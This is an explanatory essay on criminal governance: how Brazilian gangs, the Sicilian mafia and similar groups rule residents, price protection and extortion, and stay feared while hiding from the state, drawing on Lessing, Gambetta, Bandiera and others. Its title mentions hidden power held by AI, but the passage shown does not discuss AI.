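# Criminal governance: how mafias, prison gangs and cartels rule without claiming to be a state, and what this suggests about hidden power held by AI

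## What is criminal governance, and how does it differ from rule by a state or a rebel army?

In criminal governance, a criminal organisation imposes rules or restrictions on its own members, other criminals or ordinary residents. Mafias, prison gangs and drug-trafficking groups do this in prisons, poor city districts and parts of the countryside. The countries they operate in have working governments, and people under criminal rule may also vote, pay taxes and use state schools and clinics.

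Criminal governance can vary widely, as two Brazilian cities show. In many of Rio de Janeiro's favelas (low-income, largely self-built neighbourhoods), armed drug traffickers keep everyday order, and the police enter almost exclusively for raids, which are often lethal. Before dawn on 28 October 2025, about 2,500 officers prepared to enter the favelas of Alemão and Penha with 100 arrest warrants for alleged members of one trafficking group, the Comando Vermelho. Human Rights Watch's *A Strategy of Death* (2026) reports that at least 123 people were dead by the end of that day, including two children and four police officers. In the outskirts of São Paulo, by contrast, the police enter whenever they choose, and homicide is fairly rare. Yet a prison gang, the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), forbids any killing there that its leaders have not approved, and the police do not challenge that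 authority, as the political scientist Benjamin Lessing observes in *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* (2020).

Much of the research on such groups comes from Italy, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian mafia, is made up of local groups called families, overseen by a commission of bosses. The 'Ndrangheta, its counterpart in Calabria, at the southern tip of the Italian mainland, builds its groups largely around blood relatives. The Comando Vermelho (Red Command) began in Rio's prisons, where its founders learned from leftist militants held with them how to organise hunger strikes. It is a league of local bosses, each of whom controls his own favela. The PCC, which prisoners founded in São Paulo state in 1993, works through committees and rotating posts. It has more than 30,000 members, and the US Treasury calls it the largest criminal organisation in the Western Hemisphere,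 according to Correio do Povo's *Como o PCC, nascido em SP, virou alvo de Donald Trump*. In the Colombian city of Medellín, hundreds of neighbourhood gangs, or *combos*, operate beneath larger mafia organisations. Mexico's cartels traffic drugs and tend to govern along smuggling routes and in the districts where drug crops grow.

### Who is ruled, and by what rules

Many studies of criminal governance deal only with rule over civilians, meaning people who take no part in the organisation's crimes. Lessing defines it more broadly and distinguishes three levels. An organisation governs its own members, as any firm or club does. It may also govern criminals who do not belong to it, such as independent drug dealers, unaffiliated prisoners, or street gangs that take orders from a prison gang and pay it. The third level, rule over civilians, most needs explaining, because policing local residents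 brings trouble and expense to a group that seeks profit and has no interest in public office.

Lessing treats the levels together because they overlap. A PCC rule against sleeping with a member's partner necessarily binds people who never joined the PCC. A member's wife is subject to more rules than her neighbour but fewer than her husband. Practices also spread from one level to another. The PCC first held hearings to settle disputes among its own members, then extended them to other prisoners and later to the streets.

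Lessing's *Hiding in Plain Sight* distinguishes criminal governance from corruption, in which state agents break the law or criminals penetrate state offices. A gang can rule a neighbourhood without bribing anyone. The distinction is less clear for Rio's *milícias*, groups with links to the police that tax residents and present themselves as a lesser evil than the traffickers.

Extortion alone does not qualify either. By Lessing's criterion, a criminal organisation governs when its rules impinge on people's lives, routines and activities. A gang that collects money every Friday and otherwise leaves its victims alone does not govern them, because its only rule is that they pay. Nor do dealers govern if they hold a street corner and impose nothing on anyone else. Lessing excludes these cases because they are not very puzzling. Armed men have obvious reasons to take money or guard the place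 where they sell drugs, but it is less obvious why some of them also ban burglary. Under this criterion, a gang that imposed a curfew would count as governing even if it gave nothing in return, while one that handed out food and demanded nothing would be closer to a charity. Lessing suspects that few real groups sit at either extreme.

The rules themselves can reach into most of the business of a local government:

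- **Policing.** A ban on theft is among the commonest rules, and in favelas across Brazil residents regularly leave their doors unlocked. Some bans are pettier. A warning on a wall in Fortaleza, in Brazil's north-east, set the penalty for each group of gossipers at ten beatings.
- **Courts.** Gangs hear disputes and pass sentence. One Medellín resident told researchers that people sweeping the streets were often offenders whom the local gang had put to community service in place of a beating. Such courts remain in the news: Belline (2026), in *Tribunais do crime*, describes how Brazilian gangs punish people in the areas they dominate.
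- **Taxes.** Medellín businesses pay a protection fee under the name *vacuna*, "vaccine". In at least one neighbourhood there the gang will step into a domestic dispute on request, and bills both partners.
- **Markets.** Besides deciding who may sell drugs, some groups enter legal trades. In 2018 the police seized a factory that a Medellín organisation, Los Triana, had built to make *arepas*, the local maize flatbread.
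- **Politics.** Some groups ignore elections. Others sell candidates access to the voters in their area, and Rio's *milícias* have struck long-term agreements with allied politicians.

Few organisations do all of this, and their power is a poor guide to how much they do. The appendix to *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* grades each activity from low to high. For homicide, a gang at the low end wants notice of a planned killing, a stricter one requires permission, and the strictest bans all killings it has not authorised. The PCC in São Paulo is the model of the strict kind. Yet in a favela the PCC controlled in Fortaleza, Lessing found no such ban, and prior permission was "recommended, depending on who you want to kill". In Manaus, the Família do Norte gang had unquestioned control of one large favela but took little interest in disputes between residents, who settled them themselves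 or went to the police.

### Criminal rule beside companies, rebels and states

A large gang resembles a company in its bookkeeping, recruitment and discipline. It also resembles a small state because it runs courts and collects taxes, and an insurgency because it is armed. Comparing a typical case of each shows how they differ.

| | Aim | Territory | Relation to the state | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
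| **Criminal organisation** | Profit, safety and influence, seldom public office | Pockets, rarely under exclusive control | Lives inside a stronger state and partly opposes it | States outlaw it and usually refuse open talks |
| **Company** | Profit | Its own premises | Relies on state law to enforce its authority | Legal standing under state law |
| **Rebel army** | To take over, leave or reform the state | "Liberated zones" of near-exclusive control | Fights to replace it | Often seeks it, and may win a peace deal |
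| **State** | To rule and to raise revenue | Claims sole authority within its borders | Is itself the final enforcer | Other states treat it as sovereign |

A company's authority ultimately depends on someone else's force. If a dismissed worker refuses to leave the building, the manager calls the police. A gang boss has no such backing and must use his own force. He also rules people he does not employ, which lawful firms almost never do. The exceptions are colonial ventures such as the East India Company, which governed large populations in Asia. Lessing notes that home governments often forced such companies into this role.

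Rebels resemble gangs more closely than states do, because they too are armed and govern illegally. But rebels generally hold territory as a step towards taking over the state, breaking away from it or reforming it. Many criminal groups rule civilians without any such aim, and they may welcome the state's doctors and teachers. In the Brazilian city of João Pessoa, a prison gang called Okaida took over a violent favela and then banned crimes against state social workers so that they would feel safe enough to resume their visits. These are differences of degree, since some rebels govern with only a weak hold on territory, and Pablo Escobar, the Medellín drug trafficker, won a seat in Colombia's congress in 1982.

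In Lessing's account, criminal rule is set apart most sharply by its embeddedness in the domain of a stronger state, which can usually enter criminal-run areas at will. Sometimes this embeddedness is physical, as when a prison gang rules inmates while guards stand at the gate. Districts ruled by street gangs, too, often border districts full of police. Embeddedness also has a legal side, since the drug market a cartel governs is illicit only because the state has banned the drug.

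Residents end up living under what the economists Stergios Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos call a duopoly of violence, a lasting situation in which a state and a criminal organisation both use force over the same people. The two may fight, collude or leave each other alone. Residents have to know which problems to take to the gang and which to the police, and a mistake can get them killed. But they can also use the state against the gang. Even in favelas under Rio's most powerful traffickers, people punish a gang that rules badly by phoning anonymous tip lines.

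Recognition matters because governments that sign peace deals with rebels generally refuse to negotiate with criminals. Some criminal groups therefore present themselves as political. The Clan del Golfo, Colombian drug traffickers with a paramilitary past, prefer the more political-sounding name Autodefensas Gaitanistas de Colombia, and sought the kind of demobilisation deal that Colombia's guerrillas had won. The PCC, by contrast, calls itself the "Party of Crime".

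Governments also disagree about the labels. The United States' listing of the PCC and the Comando Vermelho as terrorist organisations took effect in June 2026, bypassing the Brazilian government, as Jornal do Commercio's *EUA oficializam classificação de CV e PCC como organizações terroristas* (2026) reports. Brazil has strengthened its criminal law instead. Dal Mas (2026), in *Entenda a Lei Antifacção e o que muda no combate ao crime*, describes an act, in force since 25 March, that covers "ultraviolent" criminal organisations, paramilitary groups and private militias, and reports that the Supreme Court opened a public hearing on it in August. Rio prosecutors have met to discuss using the act against groups with territorial and social control over communities, according to Jornal de Brasília's *MPRJ debate aplicação da Lei Antifacção contra facções ultraviolentas* (2026). Crimes of "social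 domination" now carry up to 40 years in prison, and Band's *Nova lei do tráfico aumenta penas para crimes de domínio social* reports the first completed investigations in Rio. Brazilian law thus now treats rule over a community as a serious crime in its own right, but neither the American label nor the Brazilian one gives a gang any standing as a government.

### Why a protection racket is not a small state

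The comparison of gangs to states owes much to the sociologist and historian Charles Tilly. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges to reduce it. He argued that governments often fit this definition because they provoke or invent many of the dangers they offer to protect their subjects from.

He borrowed the arithmetic from Frederic Lane, an economic historian of Venice. Suppose a prince raises 75 million pounds in taxes to hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line, but needs only 50 million to do it. The remaining 25 million is tribute, the profit from controlling force. A merchant among his subjects may gain too. If the merchant pays 10 pounds of the tax, and foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 for the same access to markets, he has a 5-pound advantage. In the same way, when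 a shipowner pays a corrupt union boss to prevent strikes, the boss collects tribute and the owner avoids the stoppages that hit his competitors.

Tilly argued that European states grew out of this business without anyone planning them. Lords needed money to win wars, so they subdued local rivals and set up tax offices and courts, which outlasted the wars. He meant the argument as an analogy drawn from a few centuries of European history, and admitted that it came with "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name".

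Lessing grants that a racket may sometimes grow into a state, and that gang wars may sometimes produce larger gangs with gentler rule, but rejects both as general inferences from the analogy. Tilly's lords fought at a time when many parties still shared the right to use violence. A modern gang arises where a state already exists, often a powerful one, with prisons, an army and the authority to decide what counts as a crime. On a small scale, the gang can do much of what Tilly says states do: fight outside rivals, guard clients and extract payment. But it can hardly eliminate the strongest armed rival on its own ground, because that rival is the state, and few gangs try.

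Tilly's test of legitimacy leads to the same conclusion. Following the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, he held that an authority is legitimate to the extent that other authorities are likely to confirm its decisions. Brazilian courts won't enforce the PCC's decisions as they would another court's judgments. Gangs may more closely resemble the local magnates in Tilly's history, through whom kings governed before they could afford officials in every district. The magnates had wide discretion in keeping order and were always potential rivals to the king. But they collaborated openly with the crown and could call on its soldiers, whereas a gang remains an outlaw even where the police tolerate it.

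### Turf without a sovereign claim

Criminal organisations do not declare themselves the lawful government of a territory or ask other governments to honour its borders. But many defend turf, an area they guard against rivals and where they control who comes and goes. Gangs in Rio put up barricades to stop vehicles. In less militarised Brazilian cities, drivers must lower their windows and switch off their headlights so that lookouts can see who is inside. For years Medellín had "invisible borders" between the areas of rival gangs, and residents who could not safely cross them lost touch with family and friends a few streets away.

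The PCC rules extensively with rather little of this. In the Comando Vermelho, a boss's drug business and his control of the favela are the same thing, and he cannot sell either. In the PCC, owning a drug business gives no authority over the surrounding streets, so outsiders who follow the rules may buy one. The PCC has only a light presence on the ground in the São Paulo outskirts. But prosecutors have accused it of systematic human-rights violations in the area it dominated in the city centre, where it laundered money through lodging houses, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Domínio do PCC no centro de SP tinha violações sistêmicas* (2026).

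At the other extreme, the police can enter some areas only by force. Before the October 2025 raid in Rio, a senior officer told his men that they were going to "retake that territory and, of course, assert the power of the state". They searched many homes in Penha but never entered the home of their main target, the local gang leader, a police commander told prosecutors. Smaller operations also need a show of arms. In September 2026, about 200 officers with seven armoured vehicles and air support entered an area of northern Rio to pursue another gang, the Terceiro Comando Puro. Three suspects died and 41 schools suspended classes, according to Xinhua's *3 killed, over 10 injured in Rio police raid* (2026). Lessing writes that state forces can typically get into such places but rarely stay for long.

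## How does a mafia make money from protection?

Many people pay a mafia for relief from a threat that the mafia itself created, as in Tilly's description of a racketeer. Others have sought out a mafioso and paid him willingly because he could do something for them that the courts could not. It therefore helps to distinguish protection from extortion. Protection is a service, sold under threat of force, that guards the payer against theft, cheating or rivals, while extortion is payment taken under threat with no service in return. Italian mafias have made money from both since the nineteenth century, and scholars still disagree about which is the real business.

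### A guarantee where nobody trusts anybody

In *Sicilian Mafia*, the sociologist Gambetta (1993) makes the fullest case that the protection is a real service. He describes the mafia as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection, and compares it with ordinary trades such as insurance and car-making. Much of his evidence comes from the confessions of eight mafiosi and the trials that followed, which were the work of the judge Giovanni Falcone and his colleagues in the 1980s.

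The theory starts with two people who distrust each other. A breeder wants to sell a cow to a butcher, but the butcher suspects that the animal is sick, and the breeder suspects that he won't be paid. If they can't rely on courts to enforce a contract, the sale may never happen, and both men lose out. A mafioso whom they both fear can guarantee the deal by threatening to punish whoever cheats, and each man pays him a share of the price. He can sell the same protection to a lender who wants a debt repaid or a farmer who wants his cattle left alone.

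A mafioso usually does very little for his money. *Land Reform, the Market for Protection* (Bandiera, 2002) quotes a former estate manager from a Sicilian village where cattle rustling was rampant. The robberies stopped when the estate hired a mafioso as its guard. He drew a yearly salary but inspected the farm only occasionally, because he had let it be known that he was watching it. His reputation deterred thieves, so he could protect one more client with almost no extra effort. A mafioso who guarantees deals also doesn't want to do the job too well, because if a cattle breeder and a butcher came to trust each other, they would stop paying him.

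Criminals especially need such guarantees, since no judge will enforce a drug deal. They are also easy to rob because they can't complain to the police. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *What Is the Business of Organized Crime?* (1971), argued that the racketeer's main victim is often another criminal. An illegal bookmaker is a better target than a burglar, who works in secret and keeps irregular hours. The bookmaker's customers have to be able to find him, so the racketeer can too, and his daily takings make it easy to guess what he can afford. In return, he may get little more than safety from other racketeers. If three gangs each demanded half his profits, he would close, so a gang that wants a steady income from him has to keep the other two away.

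Some of the mafia's oldest clients were legal businesses that wanted illegal price-fixing agreements enforced. When firms agree to keep prices high, each is tempted to undercut the others, and the others can't sue a firm that does. Bandiera notes that the mafia was already enforcing such an agreement among millers near Palermo in 1876.

### Ten estates and one thief

Gambetta's guarantee makes both sides of a bargain better off, but the protection in Bandiera's model can leave every buyer worse off, even though each is right to buy it.

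Until feudalism ended in Sicily in 1812, barons owned most of the land and kept private armies to guard it. Reform then broke up many of the great estates, and one historian estimates that the number of large landowners rose from 2,000 to 20,000 by 1860. The new owners lived in the cities, as the barons had, and the labourers lived in the towns where they were hired by the day, so the countryside was empty at night. The island usually had fewer than 350 policemen, many of them former bandits who colluded with their old colleagues. The barons' former guards were out of work and could sell their services to anyone.

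Suppose ten neighbouring estates each earn 100 a year, and a thief strips one of them bare every year. If none has a guard, he picks at random, so each owner expects to lose 10. Now a mafioso offers protection for 9. The thief prefers unguarded estates, so the first owner to buy saves 10 for a fee of 9. The thief then chooses among the other nine, whose owners now each expect to lose about 11. Once eight owners have bought, the last two each expect to lose 50. Once nine have bought, the last owner expects to lose all 100, so he buys too. With every estate guarded, the thief picks at random again. Each owner is back to an expected loss of 10 and has also paid 9, so together they have paid the mafioso 90 without reducing the theft.

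Each owner is better off buying protection, whatever the others do. If none of his neighbours has bought it, protection costs him 9 and saves him 10. If all of them have, his expected loss without it rises from 10 to 100. Yet all ten would do better if nobody bought, a situation game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma.

The fee is also unlikely to stay at 9. In Bandiera's model, the owners bid against one another for protection. If the mafioso left one estate unguarded, the thief would go there, and the other nine owners would each save the 10 they now expect to lose. Together they would pay 90 to keep that neighbour unprotected, so the neighbour has to offer 90 to be protected. Any of the ten could be the one left out, so they all pay 90 and the mafioso collects 900. After the fee and the expected theft, the owners on average have nothing left.

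This bidding is why the division of land matters. Let *Y* be the total income from the land, *n* the number of equal owners, and *π* the largest share of that income that the mafia can keep safe. The mafia's takings are (*n* − 1)(1 − *π*)*Y* until *n* reaches 1/(1 − *π*), and *πY* from then on. With a total income of 1,000, of which the mafia can keep 900 safe, the results are:

| Owners | Each owner pays | The mafia collects |
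|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 80 | 400 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 20 | 45 | 900 |

The land and the thefts are the same in every row. Only the number of owners competing for protection changes.

Bandiera also finds that, with *n* owners, the mafia earns most when it protects only a share (*n* − 1)/*n* of their income, or nine-tenths with ten owners. If it kept every estate perfectly safe, no owner would gain from shutting out a neighbour, and owners would stop bidding against each other. A profit-seeking mafia would therefore tolerate some thieves, and might even commission thefts itself.

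Bandiera's gloomy outcome depends on the assumption that the number of thieves is fixed, so guards only push them from one estate to the next. If guards made some thieves give up theft, the owners as a group would get something for their money. *Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, by the economists Dimico, Isopi and Olsson, models lemon growers under that more favourable assumption. An unprotected grower in the model loses his whole profit. In the paper's numerical illustration, a grower who hires the mafia still loses 69 per cent to thieves and pays about 15 per cent for protection, but he keeps the remaining 15 per cent or so. Whether a client gains from a mafia therefore depends heavily on whether it deters thieves or only redirects them.

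### Where the mafia took hold

If Bandiera is right, nineteenth-century mafias should have been strongest where land was most divided. She tested this on 70 towns in western Sicily, using a parliamentary survey from 1881. Prosecutors had described the mafia in each town (Favara's wrote that "the mafia rules as a king"), and mayors had reported whether most land was in small, medium or large holdings. Bandiera graded the prosecutors' answers from 0 for no mafia activity to 3 for very strong.

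Of the 15 towns where large estates prevailed, only three had a clearly active mafia, and none had a very strong one. Of the 55 towns with smaller holdings, 28 had a clearly active mafia, 11 of them a very strong one. Towns with divided land had a mafia score 0.71 points higher on average. The gap shrank to 0.59 once Bandiera allowed for vineyards, which were worth more than grain and so needed more guarding. This fits the theory, but fragmentation alone accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation between towns, and 22 of the towns with divided land had no mafia. Bandiera also had no figures on how many bandits worked each area or how good the local police were.

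Other researchers looked at lemon growing. Lemon shipments to the United States rose from about 454,000 boxes in 1873 to nearly 2.6 million in 1893. The trees took years to bear fruit and needed constant irrigation, and a thief could strip a grove much faster than a wheat field. One of the earliest accounts of mafia methods comes from Dr Galati, a lemon grower who complained in 1872 that a "man of honour" was using violence to make him sell his grove outside Palermo.

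Dimico and his co-authors went back to the original survey forms, on which local judges had named the most common crimes in their districts and the causes. In 127 towns across the island, citrus growing raised the chance that the judge named the mafia by about 30 percentage points. The figure fell to about 20 in an enlarged sample of 143 towns, and rose to 54 when they used only the differences in citrus growing that frost could explain, to rule out the possibility that the mafia had influenced what people planted. A judge might not have listed the mafia as a common crime, however, if it was so secure that it rarely needed violence. Buonanno, Durante and colleagues (2015) emphasise sulphur, Sicily's most valuable export. In *Poor Institutions, Rich Mines*, they argue that soaring foreign demand for it, in a place where the state barely enforced property rights, made both protection and extortion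 more profitable.

The citrus study also complicates Bandiera's result. Towns where land was highly divided were no more likely than others to have a mafia. Towns where the land reforms had taken effect were more likely to have one, but so were towns with large plantations. One explanation is that reform mattered more because it made the barons' armed guards available for hire than because it created more landowners. Gambetta had already stressed this supply of guards, as had Leopoldo Franchetti, who investigated Sicily in the 1870s.

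In the 1890s the mafia spread from the rich coast and some mining areas into much of the countryside, where the evidence suggests it served a different kind of customer. *Weak States* (Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca, 2020) connects the spread to the Peasant Fasci, socialist leagues that demanded better pay, longer contracts and a share of the land. (They had no link to the later fascists.) Landowners, estate managers and local politicians turned to the mafia to break the leagues.

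The three economists compared towns by how badly a drought hit them in the spring of 1893, because a strong mafia could stop a league from forming, which would make a direct comparison of towns with and without leagues misleading. The drought ruined harvests in parts of Sicily, and they estimate that wheat output fell by almost 85 per cent in a badly hit district. Very severe drought made a town about 35 percentage points more likely to have a league than a town that had suffered much less. Droughts in other years had no such effect on the mafia, which suggests that dry weather alone did not bring it in.

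Using the drought in this way, they find that a league raised a town's mafia score in 1900 by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, more than the gap between "little presence" and "significant presence". They estimate that the fight against the leagues may account for as much as 38 per cent of the mafia's strength across Sicily in 1900, compared with 10 per cent for its strength in 1885, 7 per cent for sulphur and 2 per cent for citrus. The estimate is rough. In the most demanding version of the test, the drought predicts the leagues only weakly by the usual statistical standards, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between about half a point and two and a half points.

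The 2 per cent for citrus is consistent with the lemon theory, since lemons may explain where mafias were in the 1880s, while the leagues explain where they went next. Lemon growers paid mafiosi to keep thieves out of their trees, whereas the landlords of 1893 paid them to keep labourers from organising. The three economists add in their VoxEU summary that mafiosi worked with the army to put down protests and kill protesters.

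### Protection or extortion?

Gambetta's critics argue that the danger comes from the mafia itself. Around 1900 a resident of the province of Trapani told an official inquiry that farmers could not work their land because the mafia stole their draught animals or burned their harvests when they refused to pay. A farmer who paid was paying the mafia to leave him alone, which is extortion by any ordinary definition. The sociologist Raimondo Catanzaro makes this argument in *Men of Respect* (1992), which puts violence at the centre of the mafioso's business and treats his protection as inseparable from the threat behind it.

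Economic theory partly supports the critics. In *From Wild West to the Godfather* (2001), Anderson and Bandiera consider a mafia that has driven out all competing guards. The most it can charge a property owner depends on how well he would fare defending himself. Robbing people who haven't paid makes self-defence less attractive, so the mafia can charge more for protection. A mafia with a monopoly therefore always has a reason to prey on those outside its protection, even if it began as an honest seller of security. Anderson and Bandiera still regard extortion as an addition to the business of protection rather than its basis.

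The sociologist Letizia Paoli objects to treating the mafia as a business. In *Mafia Brotherhoods* (2003) she describes Cosa Nostra and the 'Ndrangheta as fraternities. A recruit goes through a ritual, swears loyalty for life and takes on duties to his "brothers" that no employment contract would contain. The groups have pursued many aims, including political power over their areas, and she argues that no single trade defines them. The early evidence for such brotherhoods is mixed. A parliamentary report of 1876, which Bandiera quotes, said the mafia had no statutes, meetings or leaders, but in 1885 a court in Girgenti, now Agrigento, tried a "brotherhood" made up mainly of sulphur miners from Favara.

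Gambetta doesn't deny that mafiosi extort, but he argues that protection can be a real service even when the buyer never asked for it and the price is outrageous. Taxpayers don't choose their police either. The service can also do great harm, because protecting one person often hurts others, such as the victims of a protected cheat or the rivals who can't compete with a protected firm. Gambetta sees the brotherhood's rituals as part of the business. They work rather like a trademark, by showing who is entitled to use the mafia's frightening name.

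The case of the peasant leagues partly supports both sides of this dispute. The landlords received a real service, and Franchetti had complained in 1877 that the upper classes could have destroyed the "industry of violence" if they had wanted to. But the landlords were buying political repression, and the mafia went on to become a political force itself, which a theory about guarantees for cattle sales doesn't predict. By 1909, according to Acemoglu and his co-authors, a rise from little to significant mafia presence cut electoral competition in a town by about 30 percentage points, because votes there were concentrated on fewer candidates.

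Bandiera's own history suggests that the balance also changed over time. The mafia first built a reputation by serving the rich, then used it to extort others. Gambetta's theory best fits clients who had power of their own, such as landlords, cartels and politicians, and criminals who could not go to court. It fits small farmers and, later, small shopkeepers least well.

### The *pizzo*, public works and the town hall

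Estimates of what Italian mafias earn today vary too widely to be of much use, though the evidence about particular payments is better. Dimico and his co-authors cite a 2010 report that put the mafias' revenue at almost 180 billion euros a year, excluding outright crime. Unofficial estimates that tried to include crime reached 750 billion, almost half of Italy's national income, which is hard to believe.

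The best-known payment is the *pizzo*, the regular sum that Cosa Nostra collects from shops and firms. The word is Sicilian for "beak", and a mafioso who takes a share of other people's income is said to wet his beak. In the late 2000s SOS Impresa, an Italian traders' group that campaigns against the rackets, put the usual rate in Palermo at 200 to 500 euros a month for an ordinary shop and about 5,000 for a supermarket. *The Economics of Extortion* (2023), by the economists Luigi Balletta and Andrea Mario Lavezzi, found that the Sicilian mafia took up to 40 per cent of a small firm's profits but about 2 per cent of a large one's. A government that taxed small firms at twenty times the rate of large ones would soon face a revolt, but a shopkeeper who faces Cosa Nostra alone has little bargaining power.

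Mafiosi may attack businesses that refuse to pay. They once stole livestock and damaged orchards, and more recently they have burned down shops or planted bombs in them. The memory of a few such attacks persuades most other businesses to pay. A mafia may also collect payment by choosing a business's suppliers, telling a restaurant where to buy its fish or a builder whose cement and lorries to use. The business gets real goods, usually at a worse price than it could have found elsewhere, and the payment looks like an ordinary purchase. Unlike a cash payment, this arrangement creates jobs for the mafiosi's relatives and makes money from crime look lawfully earned.

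Public contracts offer larger sums, and the mafia again has willing customers. Suppose ten construction firms want to share out a town's road-building. They agree whose turn it is to win, and the other nine submit bids that are meant to lose. The chosen firm can then charge far more than it could under honest competition, and the extra is rent. The scheme fails if one firm cheats by bidding low to win, so the firms need someone to punish cheats and frighten off outsiders. Cosa Nostra did this in Sicily in the 1980s through Angelo Siino, a businessman whom the press called its "minister of public works", and took a share of the value of each contract. The firms in the ring got a real service, which taxpayers paid for through higher contract prices.

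In the 2000s, large companies from elsewhere in Italy came to rebuild the motorway that runs south through Calabria. Investigators found that 'Ndrangheta clans charged them 3 per cent of the value of the work and made them take on subcontractors the clans had picked.

The 'Ndrangheta has also used cocaine money to buy into lawful firms far from Calabria. *The Economic Effects of Mafia* (2022), by the economists Litterio Mirenda, Sauro Mocetti and Lucia Rizzica, matches company records from central and northern Italy with investigators' information on 'Ndrangheta families. It finds that the clans tended to enter firms that were in financial trouble, in industries that depend on public spending or suit money laundering, and that the firms' revenue then rose. An owner close to bankruptcy may well welcome such a partner at first, much as Sicilian landlords once welcomed armed guards.

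Town councils matter to all these businesses because they award contracts and grant building permits. At the national level, research cited by Acemoglu and his co-authors found that Cosa Nostra supported the Christian Democrats, long Italy's ruling party, between 1946 and 1992 and gained advantages in construction in return. Since 1991 Italian law has let the government dismiss a council that a mafia has infiltrated and appoint outside administrators. The government did so in 43 Sicilian municipalities between 2001 and 2014. It also dissolved the council of Reggio Calabria, a city of about 180,000 people in the 'Ndrangheta's home region, in 2012, and that of Brescello, a small town in the prosperous Po valley some 900 kilometres to the north, in 2016.

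## How can a group hide from the state and still be obeyed?

A Palermo shopkeeper who pays the *pizzo* has to believe that Cosa Nostra exists, that it burns down shops, and that the man asking for money comes from it. A court needs a witness, a document or a recording to convict that man. So a racket has to be notorious among the people who pay it while leaving as little evidence as possible. Catino, in *Mafia Organizations*, describes this as a dilemma with no final solution. A mafia needs violence to keep up its reputation, but frequent violence makes it more visible and attracts the police.

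A reputation built on a few attacks eases the problem, but only if other shopkeepers hear about them. Elsenbroich (2016), in *The Addio Pizzo movement*, describes an earlier computer simulation in which rackets became established only if potential victims could see punishments or learn of them. The simulation is abstract and does not use real figures for fees or damage, but its logic is sound, because a completely secret punishment would frighten only the victim.

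### What a stranger's threat is worth

Suppose a stranger walks into a shop, says he is from Cosa Nostra and demands 500 euros a month, or 6,000 a year. If he is telling the truth and the shopkeeper refuses, the shop will burn, at a cost of 30,000. If he is lying, nothing will happen. Let *p* be the chance that he is a real mafioso, *H* the harm he threatens and *F* the fee. A shopkeeper who weighs only the money pays when

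*p* × *H* > *F*

In this case the victim pays if he thinks the chance of punishment is greater than one in five. Elsenbroich points out that fees are usually small compared with the possible harm, so the victim's decision depends mainly on how likely he thinks punishment is.

Impostors exploit that fear and also weaken it. *Payment, Protection and Punishment* (Smith and Varese, 2001) models repeated dealings between mafiosi, businesses and "fakers", opportunists who demand money in the mafia's name. If shopkeepers pay everyone who sounds like a mafioso, faking becomes an easy way to make money and more people try it. The table assumes that a real mafioso always punishes a refusal, that an impostor never does, and that a person demanding money is equally likely to be either.

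| Impostors for each real mafioso | Chance that the stranger is real | Expected loss from refusing | The shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30,000 | pays |
| 1 | 50% | 15,000 | pays |
| 3 | 25% | 7,500 | pays |
| 5 | 17% | 5,000 | refuses |
| 9 | 10% | 3,000 | refuses |

Refusing to pay also lets the shopkeeper find out whether he is dealing with a real mafioso. An impostor goes away. A real mafioso has little choice but to burn the shop and make sure people notice, because if he lets the refusal pass, he looks like an impostor and the neighbours will refuse him too. The fire frightens shopkeepers into paying again, which attracts new impostors.

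Smith and Varese conclude that a world with mafias in it is inherently turbulent, contrary to the popular image of racketeers in perfect control of their territory. A change in policing, a succession dispute or even inflation can set off violence, which often lasts until people have settled again on whom to fear. More active policing, for instance, would lower the chance that even a real mafioso could carry out his threat, which has the same effect for the shopkeeper as the arrival of more impostors.

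The arithmetic also gives a mafia a reason to charge less. Shopkeepers stop paying 6,000 euros a year once there are more than four impostors for each mafioso, but they keep paying 3,000 until there are more than nine. *In the Name of the Godfather* (Merlino, 2013) reports that Bernardo Provenzano, who took over Cosa Nostra in the mid-1990s, cut the protection fee substantially. He wanted the state to lose interest in the organisation after his predecessor's bombings, and a lower fee takes less arson to enforce.

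The records of Sicilian extortion cases that Elsenbroich summarises fit the model fairly well. In 22 per cent of the cases, researchers found no intimidation or could not detect any, as one would expect where the mafia's name alone was enough to make people pay. Threats against people led to harm 23 per cent of the time, and threats against property 63 per cent of the time, usually through arson. Burning a shop's shutter advertises the racket at less risk than killing someone. But such records probably exaggerate both violence and defiance, because victims who pay quietly seldom appear in them. In these cases 27 per cent of victims resisted, at a time when about 80 per cent of businesses were still paying.

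### Proving that one is a real criminal

Like the shopkeeper, criminals need to know whether the people they deal with are genuine, and a mistake can send them to prison. *Codes of the Underworld* (Gambetta, 2009) studies how they convince each other. Evidence is persuasive when an impostor couldn't or wouldn't produce it. An undercover officer can learn the slang and buy the clothes, but he can't commit a murder to prove himself, so a gang that demands a serious crime from its recruits will keep him out. A long prison sentence is a good credential for the same reason. Clothes and manner are poor credentials because anyone can copy them from films, as some real gangsters have.

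Criminals also tell each other about their crimes, which gives each of them something to hold over the other. Washington Monthly's *How violence is a source of trust* (2013) describes a study of police wiretaps on a clan of the Camorra (the Naples mafia) and a Russian group active in Italy. The researchers counted 1,370 contacts among the clan's core members and 295 among the Russians. In the Camorra clan, kinship with the boss brought members into more frequent contact, but in both groups, shared knowledge of violent acts also made people more likely to deal with each other. Building trust this way is risky because anyone who hears a confession can later repeat it to the police.

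Cosa Nostra has a simpler method for its own members. In 2007, police found a list of rules in the hideout of Salvatore Lo Piccolo, a Palermo boss. One rule forbids a member to introduce himself to another member. A third man who knows both has to do it. The rule keeps out impostors and makes it harder for a member who turns informer to find out who else belongs.

### Silence and go-betweens

Schneider and Schneider's *Omertà* describes the code of silence that protected mafiosi in the rural Sicilian town where the two anthropologists lived in the 1960s. The code forbade cooperation with the police, even by a man convicted of someone else's crime. A member who broke it could expect death, and his killers might display his body with the tongue cut out. Bosses also set money aside for arrested members' lawyers and provided for prisoners' families, including a daughter's dowry, so a prisoner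 who talked risked losing that support as well as his life.

Ordinary residents kept silent too. The Schneiders often heard a phrase that translates as "I don't know anything about it, and never did." Fear was one reason, but people also depended on mafiosi and their friends for jobs, licences and help with officials. For years, courts released accused mafiosi for "insufficient evidence". At elections, mafiosi got round the secret ballot by telling a voter they distrusted to mark an unusual combination of candidates, then listening for that combination at the public count.

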